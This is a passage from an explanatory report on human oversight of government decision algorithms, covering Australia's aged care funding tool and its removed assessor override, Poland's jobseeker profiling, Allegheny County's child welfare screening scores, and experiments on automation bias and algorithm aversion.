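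However, the public cannot find out from the register who the owner is, and a policy cannot give the owner a statutory power. If the system applies rules that a minister has made, the owner can report a fault but may be unable to correct it.

A more serious gap is that the policy covers only AI. Robodebt's main calculation was a division, so the policy probably would not have covered it. It may not cover the aged care assessment tool either. HelloCare (2025), a website about aged care, reports that the health department insists the tool is a rule-based process and not AI. If the department is right, the policy does not require anyone to own the tool, although the tool's results affect people's lives at least as much as those of many AI tools.

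### From an interview to a funding level

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for help that lets older people stay in their homes. It began on 1 November 2025, when the new Aged Care Act took effect. To join, an older person meets an assessor, who asks about their physical, cognitive and social needs and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. The IAT includes 11 clinically validated tests, which the assessor uses as needed.

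An algorithm then places the person in one of eight funding levels. According to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, level 1 is worth about A$10,700 a year and level 8 about A$78,100, and being placed one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The algorithm can also place someone in a separate, more basic programme, or find them ineligible for ongoing home support. A second algorithm decides how urgent the case is, which affects how long the person waits for the money.

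In internal messages released under freedom of information law, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), officials describe the IAT's funding algorithm as having three layers. It starts with what the person can do, such as walking or washing without help. It then accounts for how well the person's current arrangements meet their needs. Finally, it allows for compounding factors, which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and help.

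Suppose Joan is 84, has early dementia and lives with her husband, who cooks and reminds her to take her pills. Someone with the same physical abilities could receive a different level if they had no one at home to help, or had a condition that made care harder to provide.

The Aged Care Rules spell out the first two layers. In October 2025 an official noted in an email that the rules do not specify the regression equations behind the third. These equations estimate a number by giving each of several answers a weight, and without the weights nobody could work out Joan's level from the rules alone. The official thought that outside experts could still examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". That is true of its design, but experts would also need to see the equations.

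The department built the algorithm on data from a 2023 trial in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments. According to the Hindustan Times article, the best way to develop such a tool is to assess many people, record the care they go on to need and check whether that care leads to good outcomes. The article found no public evidence that the department had done this. Instead, experts used the assessment answers to estimate how much support a person would need.

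Taylor Fry, the consultancy that reviewed New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, also reviewed the data from this trial. It found that assessors rarely used the cognitive tests, including the one designed for Indigenous Australians, during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. The department may therefore have had less evidence about people like Joan, and critics now say that the algorithm underestimates cognitive needs. But Taylor Fry did not examine the algorithm, so its review cannot show whether the missing tests caused any underestimation.

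Taylor Fry also advised the department that it would be prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding directly. Its opinion rested partly on the possibility that a person would still make the final decision, and its remit did not cover whether the system was good enough to replace that person.

### Who decides Joan's level

The System Governor, who heads the department, holds the legal power to decide, and officials known as assessment delegates exercise it. They approve a person's access to services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act and decide the funding level under section 78. In 2025 Parliament also addressed Lord Sales's question of whether the law allows a machine to take part, by amending the Act to clarify the authority for automating administrative processes (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Aged care legislation summary of amendments*,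 2025).

A delegate therefore makes a formal decision about Joan. But section 78 requires the delegate to follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules, and rule 81-10 sets criteria for every level. The department reads that rule as allowing only the ongoing level that the algorithm produces. On this reading, the delegate has the legal power to make the decision but cannot choose a different ongoing level.

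| Person | Role | What they can do if they think an ongoing funding level is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Interviews the older person, enters the answers and prepares a support plan | Check the answers, but accept the level |
| Assessment delegate | Formally decides the level | Request correction of an error within 42 days, but not choose another level |
| Older person | Receives the decision | Ask the department to review it within 28 days |
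| System Governor | Holds the power that delegates exercise | Change a result in exceptional circumstances, under a route expected in January 2027 |
| Minister for Aged Care | Makes the rules | Amend the criteria for everyone |

In January 2026, Sam Rae, the Minister for Aged Care and Seniors, used his power to amend the provisions on classification and priority, through the *Aged Care Legislation Amendment (2026 Measures No. 1) Rules 2026*. So the minister is best placed to change how the system treats people like Joan, though he will never see her file.

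### How assessors lost the override

In May 2025, before this restriction applied, the department's guide for assessment staff allowed them to accept or adjust the IAT's results, and the software had buttons for doing so, according to HelloCare.

The department changed the instructions on 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began. The new assessment manual limited overrides to residential care and certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. Assessors were not to use an override to move someone from one ongoing home support level to another. Managers telephoned the assessment organisations to explain the change, using a script that described it as resting on "clear legal guidance". In a list of expected questions, the department confirmed that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people either, though they should consider using culturally appropriate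 tests.

The override button remained because assessors still needed it for the permitted cases, and the software asked for a reason each time they used it. From 1 November the department monitored its use. If overrides did not follow the guidance, the department planned to raise them with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, taking "a supportive and educational approach" at first. The organisations had won five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national auditor, ANAO. Contracts of that size give employers good reason to discourage their staff from using the button.

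The assessor had a working "reject" button, but her instructions did not let her use it to give Joan the next level up. The usual worry about human oversight is instead what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a "reject" button that does nothing.

Whether the law required this is less clear than the script suggested. Senator Paul Scarr, who sits on the committee that scrutinises rules made by ministers, found the ban in the department's user guide. He told the Senate that rule 81-10 did not mention overrides and that nobody had suggested to the committee that guidelines would prohibit them (Scarr 2026, *Senate Speech*).

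The department could answer that the rule did not need to mention overrides, because if Joan met the criteria for level 3 and not those for level 4, a delegate who chose level 4 would be breaking the law. This holds only if the criteria determine the level in every case. If they leave any room for judgement, the delegate has discretion, and a user guide that forbids using it looks like the fettering that administrative law prohibits. The missing regression equations make it harder to tell whether the criteria leave such room, because delegates could not check for themselves whether a level met the full criteria.

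In October 2025, the department's staff were discussing guidance for difficult cases, and one official thought that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue".

### The case for consistent results

The department removed the override so that people with similar abilities and needs would receive the same funding. This is a serious argument. If one assessor is generous and another strict, a person's funding depends partly on who visits. Home care money is also limited, so a generous decision in one town can lengthen the wait for someone in another. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help in June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Human discretion can also favour articulate people with persistent relatives.

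About 113,000 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to the ANAO. An opponent of restoring the override warned that "unfettered discretion" for assessors would undermine fairness and slow access, the sector news site Aged Care Insite reported.

But the algorithm can only treat people alike if their recorded answers are alike. Two assessors may interview Joan and record different answers, particularly if she is having a good day or her husband answers for her. Each of the 11 tests also has its own error rate, and the errors compound when the tool combines the results. If the algorithm gives too little weight to dementia, it will consistently underfund everyone with dementia. To rule this out, the department would need evidence about actual care needs, not just consistent results.

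Removing the override also made it harder for the department to find such errors by looking for patterns in the overrides, as Canada's 2024 consultation draft proposed. The Australian department did promise to monitor the algorithm's results and welcomed feedback from the assessment organisations. It also recorded the overrides, but said this was to make sure assessors stopped using them.

### Reviews, and people editing the answers

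Joan or her representative can ask the department to review the decision. About 800 people had asked for a review when the Hindustan Times article appeared, compared with more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. However, people often do not know why they received their level, and the process can be cumbersome and stressful.

Aged Care Guide lists the outcomes of 541 review requests. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, so they changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong result, so 59% cannot be the error rate for the whole system, but it does suggest that many complaints were sound. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, though providers benefit financially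 when their clients receive more funding.

Assessors keep some influence over the result because they decide what to enter. The department described this as the place for their clinical judgement. Writing that Joan "often" rather than "sometimes" forgets to turn off the stove could change her level.

In August 2026 the department also introduced a way to edit completed assessments. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes an expert's complaint that the change created inefficiencies and avoided deeper questions about the tool. Editing should help when an assessor has made a mistake. But if the answers are right and the algorithm still assigns the wrong level, the only way to correct it is to change a true answer to a false one. There is no evidence that assessors do this often. If they did, the department's data would make the algorithm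 look more accurate than it was, because the changed answers would hide the assessors' disagreement with it.

The department attributed some wrong results to the assessors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. An assessor who makes a wrong entry should answer for it. But when the entries are accurate, she cannot prevent the error, and blaming her creates the arrangement that Gaube and colleagues warned about.

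### The Ombudsman's report

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation of the IAT. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported it (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). In his report, published on 26 October, Anderson concluded that the department had administered the tool unreasonably and that current law gave assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

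On that last point the Ombudsman broadly agreed with the department about the effect of the law, but he strongly criticised how the law came to have that effect. He wrote that the department did not, and perhaps still does not, "understand key components of the legal framework it created", according to Orange City Life, a local news outlet. He added that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". This undercuts the main argument of the department, which had justified removing the assessors' judgement by promising consistency.

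He also found that the department had not complied with the two Robodebt recommendations on automated decisions. The public could not see how answers became results, and no body monitored and audited the system as the Royal Commission had recommended. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results, which would be a good practical test of whether the recommendation had been met.

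The department pointed to the 22,000 assessments in the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 in 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that these trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation. Both accounts can be accurate. The department had tried out its questions on many people, and had partly followed Taylor Fry's advice by using the tool before it controlled funding so tightly. But according to Aged Care Guide, officials acknowledged at a Senate hearing that they had never trialled the algorithm itself before its launch.

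The findings on capability received less attention than those on the override. The department had not ensured that assessment organisations met the quality-control requirements in their contracts, or verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. Comprehensive assessments with the IAT require clinical assessors, while non-clinical assessors can complete the simpler home support ones, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026). An unqualified person in a clinical role could misjudge a test result, and the algorithm would turn the mistake into a funding level that nobody was allowed to change.

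In *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned* (Egan, 2026), two experienced former assessors described related problems of poor training, cut corners and unrealistic expectations about how many people they could assess. Two people who left their jobs cannot represent a national workforce, but their account fits with the Ombudsman's finding that the department was not checking.

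Anderson made ten recommendations. The most prominent was a change in the law to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Press reports disagree about who would hold this power. EconoTimes names the delegates, while UA.News and others refer to assessors. The difference would matter because the delegate has the legal power, but the assessor has met the older person. Other recommendations included a thorough review of the rules behind the algorithm, clearer explanations of how to seek a review, and stronger audits, according to UA.News and *Aide à domicile*, an article in the French magazine Social Mag.

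The Ombudsman found that the department could not show that the system was fair, and had prevented its own staff from correcting it when it was unfair. He did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or estimate how often they were wrong. His report includes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months, but one case cannot show how common such waits are.

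### The override bill and the escalation route

The Senate had already tried to restore the override. On 2 July 2026 it passed a bill sponsored jointly by the Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock, which the governing Labor Party opposed. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the IAT had under-identified a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. An assessor could move Joan up a level but could not move a wealthier neighbour down, so the change would protect people from underfunding but would also tend to increase the programme's cost.

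To become law, the bill also had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In November a Senate committee was still asking for an immediate change in the law, which suggests the House had not passed the bill.

Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae promised a different solution around the time of the Senate vote. Assessors could refer contested results to the System Governor, who could change them in "extenuating circumstances". The minister called it a safety net for people "whose circumstances don't fit neatly into a tool". The government expects the process to start in January 2027.

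Unlike individual assessors deciding alone, a central team would see disputed cases from the whole country, so it could treat them alike and might notice that the algorithm kept failing people with the same disease. But it would be slower, and its members would judge Joan from her file without having met her. The Ombudsman doubted that the route was sufficient.

The test may matter more than who applies it. Under the government's route, the test is whether someone's circumstances are exceptional, while under the Ombudsman's recommendation it is whether the result is clinically inappropriate. If the algorithm underestimates dementia in general, Joan's circumstances are not exceptional, because tens of thousands of people share them, and a test designed for unusual cases could reject them all.

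The Senate committee's interim report, published in November, made 19 recommendations about Support at Home. It called for a law that lets people intervene at the point of assessment, so that older people would not have to dispute a wrong decision afterwards. Senators argued that the two algorithms often underestimated people's needs. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that the committee linked the flawed scoring to delays that pushed people into hospital or residential care too early.

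Yesil, a doctor who writes about AI in health care, also points out that an override would not fix the underlying faults in the software. It would also give more authority to a workforce whose qualifications the department had not checked. People who have the power to override may not use it. Officials in Poland could change a computer's profile of a jobseeker but seldom did.

The government has responded cautiously. The department only "noted" the Ombudsman's main recommendation. Ministers said they would consider his report carefully and announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priority. The review should reach Parliament in the first half of 2027, by which time the algorithm will have been deciding people's funding for well over a year. Any pressure to act sooner will probably have to come from Parliament.

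### Disability insurance and a general law

Australia will soon face the same question over disability support. The National Disability Insurance Scheme is moving towards computer-guided planning tools that generate a budget after someone assesses a person's needs, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. A disability insurance bill introduced in 2026 deals with automating evaluative determinations, a term that suggests decisions in which someone must weigh the facts of a case. Setting a budget for a person whose condition changes from week to week seems to be such a decision, but if the law obliges the planner to accept the computed figure, the planner has nothing left to evaluate. In late 2024, the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on the general framework for automated decisions that the Royal Commission recommended. Until Parliament enacts such a framework,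 the Act behind each programme will determine whether an official may depart from the computer's result.

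## Poland and Allegheny County: reviewers who were allowed to disagree

Australia's aged care assessors cannot change the funding level an algorithm gives an older person. Staff in Polish job centres could change the category a computer suggested for an unemployed person, but they almost never did. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the staff who screen calls to the child protection hotline can also reject a computer's advice, and they did so in about a third of the cases where its recommendation was strongest.

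### How Poland sorted unemployed people

When Poland's Ministry of Labour and Social Policy began work on its profiling scheme in 2012, registered unemployment had reached 13.4%, and there was little money to help people back to work. The year before, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people had taken part in a programme such as training or subsidised work. Local governments ran the job centres, so the ministry could not tell them whom to help. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) argues that profiling, which began in 2014, was the ministry's attempt to regain control over who got the programmes.

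The profiling software used a 24-question questionnaire. It filled in eight answers, such as the person's age, sex, education and length of unemployment, from existing records. A job centre counsellor interviewed the person and chose the other 16 answers from fixed lists. The ministry advised counsellors to hide these lists because it feared that people would cheat.

Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. The software added the points into two totals, one for the person's distance from the labour market and one for their readiness to work. It multiplied the totals by coefficients, compared the result with fixed thresholds and suggested one of three profiles:

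- **Profile I** was for people who seemed likely to find work soon. They could use job placement services and a few other kinds of help if the job centre saw a good reason.
- **Profile II** gave access to the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs, but people could lose all their entitlements if they did not co-operate.
- **Profile III** was for people who seemed furthest from work. It excluded them from all the regular programmes, and job centres rarely ran the special ones that remained open to them.

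According to the German research institute HIIG, 2% of unemployed people were in Profile I, 65% in Profile II and 33% in Profile III. People in Profile III could expect almost no help, and they had no separate right to appeal against their profile.

The law required help to suit each person's needs, but the ministry tuned the formula to produce groups of a chosen size. It first aimed to put 60% of people in Profile II and 20% in each of the others, then later quietly changed the target to 70% and 15%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found no statistical analysis of people's needs or job prospects behind the profiles. A counsellor who thought a profile was wrong was therefore partly disagreeing with a decision about how to divide the budget.

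### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

Counsellors had the final say and could change a profile in the software, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Later research put the share higher, though still below 4%. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many knew about the option and had been willing to use it.

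Counsellors had to spend time typing a justification to change a profile, but not to accept the computer's suggestion. The software also warned them that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system", and the ministry could inspect these records. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The article is by a co-author of a critical report on the scheme, written for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation.

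Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. Some offices held the interviews in open rooms where others could overhear, which made it harder for people to talk about illness or debt.

The ministry's training material also described the option narrowly, saying that counsellors could change the profile if they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and answers. This treats an override mainly as a way to catch dishonest claimants, but counsellors also needed one when the questionnaire left out something important.

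Homelessness, for example, was not among the 22 possible answers to the question about obstacles to work. One counsellor chose "too much competition" if she thought a homeless person's only problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if the problem was hygiene. Others asked about related difficulties that were on the list, or made sure a homeless person ended up in Profile III whatever the score.

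Counsellors could therefore influence a result by choosing different answers, and the override figures did not count these choices. Australia created the same weakness when it let assessors edit their answers but not the result. In the Polish records, counsellors appeared to agree with the computer nearly every time, but some had decided on the profile before the computer produced it.

Practice also varied between offices. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that some staff let the computer decide, while others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment. Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* (2025) groups the influences on these counsellors' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Earlier research had concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on computers. Those limitations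 would not explain why a counsellor with five minutes and a warning on her screen did not change a profile.

### How the Polish scheme ended

The ministry refused to disclose the scoring rules until an administrative court ruled in 2016 that they were public information. Fundacja Panoptykon, which had based its report on interviews and statistics from 100 job centres, could then publish the questions and the points. This helped unemployed people understand their profiles and helped some manipulate the results, as the ministry had feared.

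Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which examines public spending, found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The formula scored women differently from men and was more likely to place single mothers, disabled people and rural residents in Profile III. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted to change it.

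In *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights objected that the law let job centres use people's data without proper guarantees. The Tribunal's judgment of 6 June 2018, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, struck down the data provision, with effect after 12 months, because the minister had listed the types of data in a regulation and the constitution required a statute. But the Tribunal upheld the lack of a separate appeal, and it did not rule on whether a counsellor with a few minutes per person could correct the computer.

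The government abolished profiling rather than rewrite the provision, and the scheme ended in 2019. Several bodies had held the ministry to account, but mainly for secrecy, discrimination and its handling of data. The ruling that led to the scheme's abolition would have been the same even if counsellors had corrected every mistake.

### The child welfare score in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Its child protection hotline receives thousands of calls a year, and the county cannot investigate them all. State rules require an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse. A call screener decides whether to investigate vaguer ones, such as a report that a child lives in a dirty home. If the screener "screens in" a call, a social worker visits the family.

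The tool gives these calls a score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the two statistical models behind it. One estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home, and the other the chance that someone will report the child again. Both use county records, including those on earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health. The software converts each estimate to a score and shows the screener the highest score for any child in the case.

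Screeners can depart from most scores without asking anyone. But if a child's score for removal from home is 18 or more, the case is labelled a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop it. Despite the label, supervisors do let screeners drop such cases.

### What happened when the tool showed wrong scores

For a time, a fault in the county's software made database queries wrongly return zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so a parent with a criminal record, for example, could appear to have none. Many scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors into real children's cases, but De-Arteaga and colleagues used the accident to test whether screeners noticed them.

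The researchers recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. The data covered 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, including the period before the tool was introduced, and left out cases where the screener had no choice.

The tool changed which families the county investigated, though the overall share stayed at about 45%. Among cases that the correct score would have labelled mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. Screeners investigated 66% of the cases that the software actually labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory only because of an error.

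Screeners more reliably noticed scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers' visits supported these choices. The county later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

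Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except among the highest scores. They still sent investigators to 57% of the families with a false mandatory label, compared with 45% for calls overall. What the caller said may have justified some of those visits. But a mistaken investigation can be traumatic for a family, and the approval rule makes it easier to investigate a family than to leave it alone.

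A "wrong" score in this study is one that differed from what the tool should have shown. The study therefore shows that screeners could often correct a data fault, but not whether they would notice when a tool that was working normally misjudged a family.

### Racial disparities with and without the screeners

Cheng and colleagues concluded in a 2022 paper that if the county had followed the tool alone, it would have investigated 71.0% of Black children and 51.0% of white children. Screeners using the tool investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, reducing the gap from 20 percentage points to 9.

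County staff then told the researchers that their data contained errors, including some in the numbers that identified individual children, and supplied a corrected set. The researchers published new results in April 2022, in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues' *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*. The corrected figures, which exclude cases where screeners had no choice, were:

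| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main finding held, since screeners using the tool produced a much smaller gap between Black and white children than the tool alone. The simulation assumed the county would investigate every child the tool rated as high risk, which would have meant many more investigations than it carried out. But this doesn't explain the whole difference. Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, and were 16% more likely with screeners.

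The table also shows that the gap was almost the same before the county had a tool. Screeners kept the algorithm's larger disparity out of their decisions, but there is little sign that the algorithm reduced theirs. Risk scores may reduce disparities elsewhere. In *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment on child protection, giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

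The original analysis also found that the tool alone was more accurate than screeners using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, the screeners were slightly ahead, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and the researchers decided that they could no longer say which was more accurate. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal from home, which is one of the outcomes the tool predicts, and because screeners said they were not trying to predict those outcomes.

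### Criticism of the tool and the county's defence

Critics object to the data as well as the scores. A family that relies on public benefits and public mental health care appears in far more county records than a richer family that pays for private care. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports the argument that poor and minority families already live under heavier surveillance, and that tools such as Allegheny's pick up the resulting bias. A screener who drops one case does not remove this bias from later scores.

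A local campaign page, *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, lists criticism from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, along with Associated Press stories about scrutiny by the US Justice Department and the possibility that an AI tool flags parents with disabilities. These allegations are serious, but the scrutiny does not establish that the county broke the law.

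The county mainly argues that screeners had to make life-altering decisions with little information, as the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County DHS using algorithm to assist in child welfare screening* (2017) reported. County records hold hundreds of items on a family, too many to use systematically in every case. The county also commissioned an ethical analysis before launch and an evaluation afterwards, according to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). De-Arteaga and colleagues praised its openness about the software fault as unusual. The county did better than the Polish ministry, which released its scoring rules only after losing in court. But openness doesn't answer the objection about surveillance, because the tool still learns from the same records.

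The county has kept the tool. In March 2026, Santoro's *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* described it as one of the systems local governments were using. Santoro argues that reviewers usually come in after others have chosen a system's objectives and data. This was true in both places. Polish counsellors and Pennsylvanian screeners could not change the formulas, so only the ministry or the county could correct a fault that affected everyone.

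### Why it was easier to disagree in Allegheny

Staff in both places had formal authority to disagree, so something else must explain the difference between the two places. Nobody has tested the possible causes separately, and the two jobs are very different, so any explanation is tentative.

Access to information is probably the best explanation for the difference. Screeners in Allegheny County had heard the call, which the tool could not use, and they could open the underlying county records. When the software read a parent's record as blank, they could still find the correct entry. In Poland, counsellors had supplied 16 of the 24 answers, so the profile largely summarized what they had just entered. They might know something important that the form left out, but they had no separate records that could show the result was wrong.

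Information is useless to reviewers who don't have time to read it. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that screeners had time to inspect the records, but not how much. The average Polish interview left no time to check anything.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that having learned the job without a score helped the screeners. Polish counsellors had worked without profiling before 2014, so such experience alone can't explain why the two groups behaved differently, though it could still be necessary. The Allegheny tool is now ten years old, and many of the people using it have probably never screened calls without it. The New Zealand proposal to keep new staff away from AI for six months was meant to deal with this problem.

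In both systems, disagreeing took more effort than agreeing. In Allegheny, however, the extra step applied only to dropping the highest-risk cases, and a supervisor took part before the decision took effect, so a screener who got approval shared responsibility for it. A Polish counsellor had to justify every change alone, and others could object later. A change also did less for the client, because moving to Profile II only let them apply for programmes that had too few places. Job centres could earn extra money, including staff bonuses, for good results, which encouraged them to give those places to people who were likely to find work anyway.

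### What an override rate can and cannot show

The two rates measure different things, so they don't show that Allegheny had good oversight and Poland had bad oversight. The Polish 0.58% is a share of all profiles, while the 34% in Allegheny is a share of the cases with a mandatory label. Screeners could also drop one of those cases without disagreeing with the score, because they had to consider more than risk. For example, the county could not investigate everyone, and the family might have had a visit the month before.

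A low rate can mean that the outputs are good, or that reviewers do not check them, are afraid to change them, or have already adjusted the inputs. The Polish rate alone fits all four explanations, but it looks bad alongside other evidence, such as the length of the interviews, the complaints of the job centres and the counsellors' own accounts of how they handled homelessness.

A high override rate can mean that reviewers catch many errors, but also that they distrust a useful tool or override it out of prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of American judges who used risk scores to decide whether to jail people before trial. The judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in incarceration. An auditor who looked only at the override rate might have taken it as a sign of independent judgement.

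The evidence from Allegheny is stronger because it shows which labels screeners overrode. They dropped 34% of all cases with a mandatory label but 43% of those where the label was wrong, so they disagreed more often when they had reason to, although they still missed many false labels. Researchers could make this comparison only because a software fault had produced errors that they could later identify, and an agency that never plants or discovers errors cannot do the same.

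Even so, agencies have good reason to record overrides. In Poland, such records might have revealed how badly the questionnaire dealt with homelessness. But Polish counsellors knew that the ministry could use the records to check on them, and this was one reason there were so few overrides to study.

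## Experiments on reviewers, and the argument for testing institutions instead

In an experiment, researchers can choose what advice people see instead of waiting for a software fault like the one in Allegheny County. They can also compare reviewers who had a computer's help with reviewers who had none. But nobody loses a benefit if the participants are careless, so experiments are a better guide to how people respond to a machine than to how often a real agency gets cases wrong.

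People can make two opposite mistakes with a machine's advice. Automation bias leads them to accept advice they should question. A clerk may stop a payment because the system recommends it, although a payslip in the file contradicts it, or ignore a suspicious claim because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion leads people to prefer human judgement even after seeing evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which mistake is likely to dominate. Complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely on a system too much.

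### Advice that confirms what people already think

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. In the first, each participant received a prediction about a teacher's performance from either an algorithm or an expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

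The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and it gave the same result. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

The third experiment tested civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because it relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the officials may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

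Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. An experienced officer may therefore reject a faulty recommendation because it looks wrong, but a prejudiced officer may reject a sound one for the same reason, so a fair system cannot be relied on to correct a biased user.

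For a benefits agency, the risk is greatest when the system's errors match the caseworker's prejudices. If a fraud model wrongly flags people from a neighbourhood that the caseworker already distrusts, she has little reason to question the flag.

### The European hiring and lending experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested what happens when reviewers oversee a system that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers against the clock to simulate doing a job. They also received money, which tripled, and chose how much to return, to simulate repaying a loan.

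The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which made them less accurate on the researchers' data, at 84.5% compared with about 91%.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw recommendations from a fair model and a third saw recommendations from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. They also showed both groups that saw recommendations how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

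Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair model and turned into a bias against women with the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, although they knew which one they were using.

They did not follow either model blindly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. So a reviewer can reject a system's advice quite often and still pass on some of its discrimination.

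The experiment was a hard test for the reviewers. They had only the information that the model had, whereas the call screeners in Allegheny County had separate records in which they could find an error. They also earned more if their chosen applicants performed well, and most would have made significantly more money by following the model every time, whether it was fair or not. A caseworker with access to the full file and no bonus at stake might do better.

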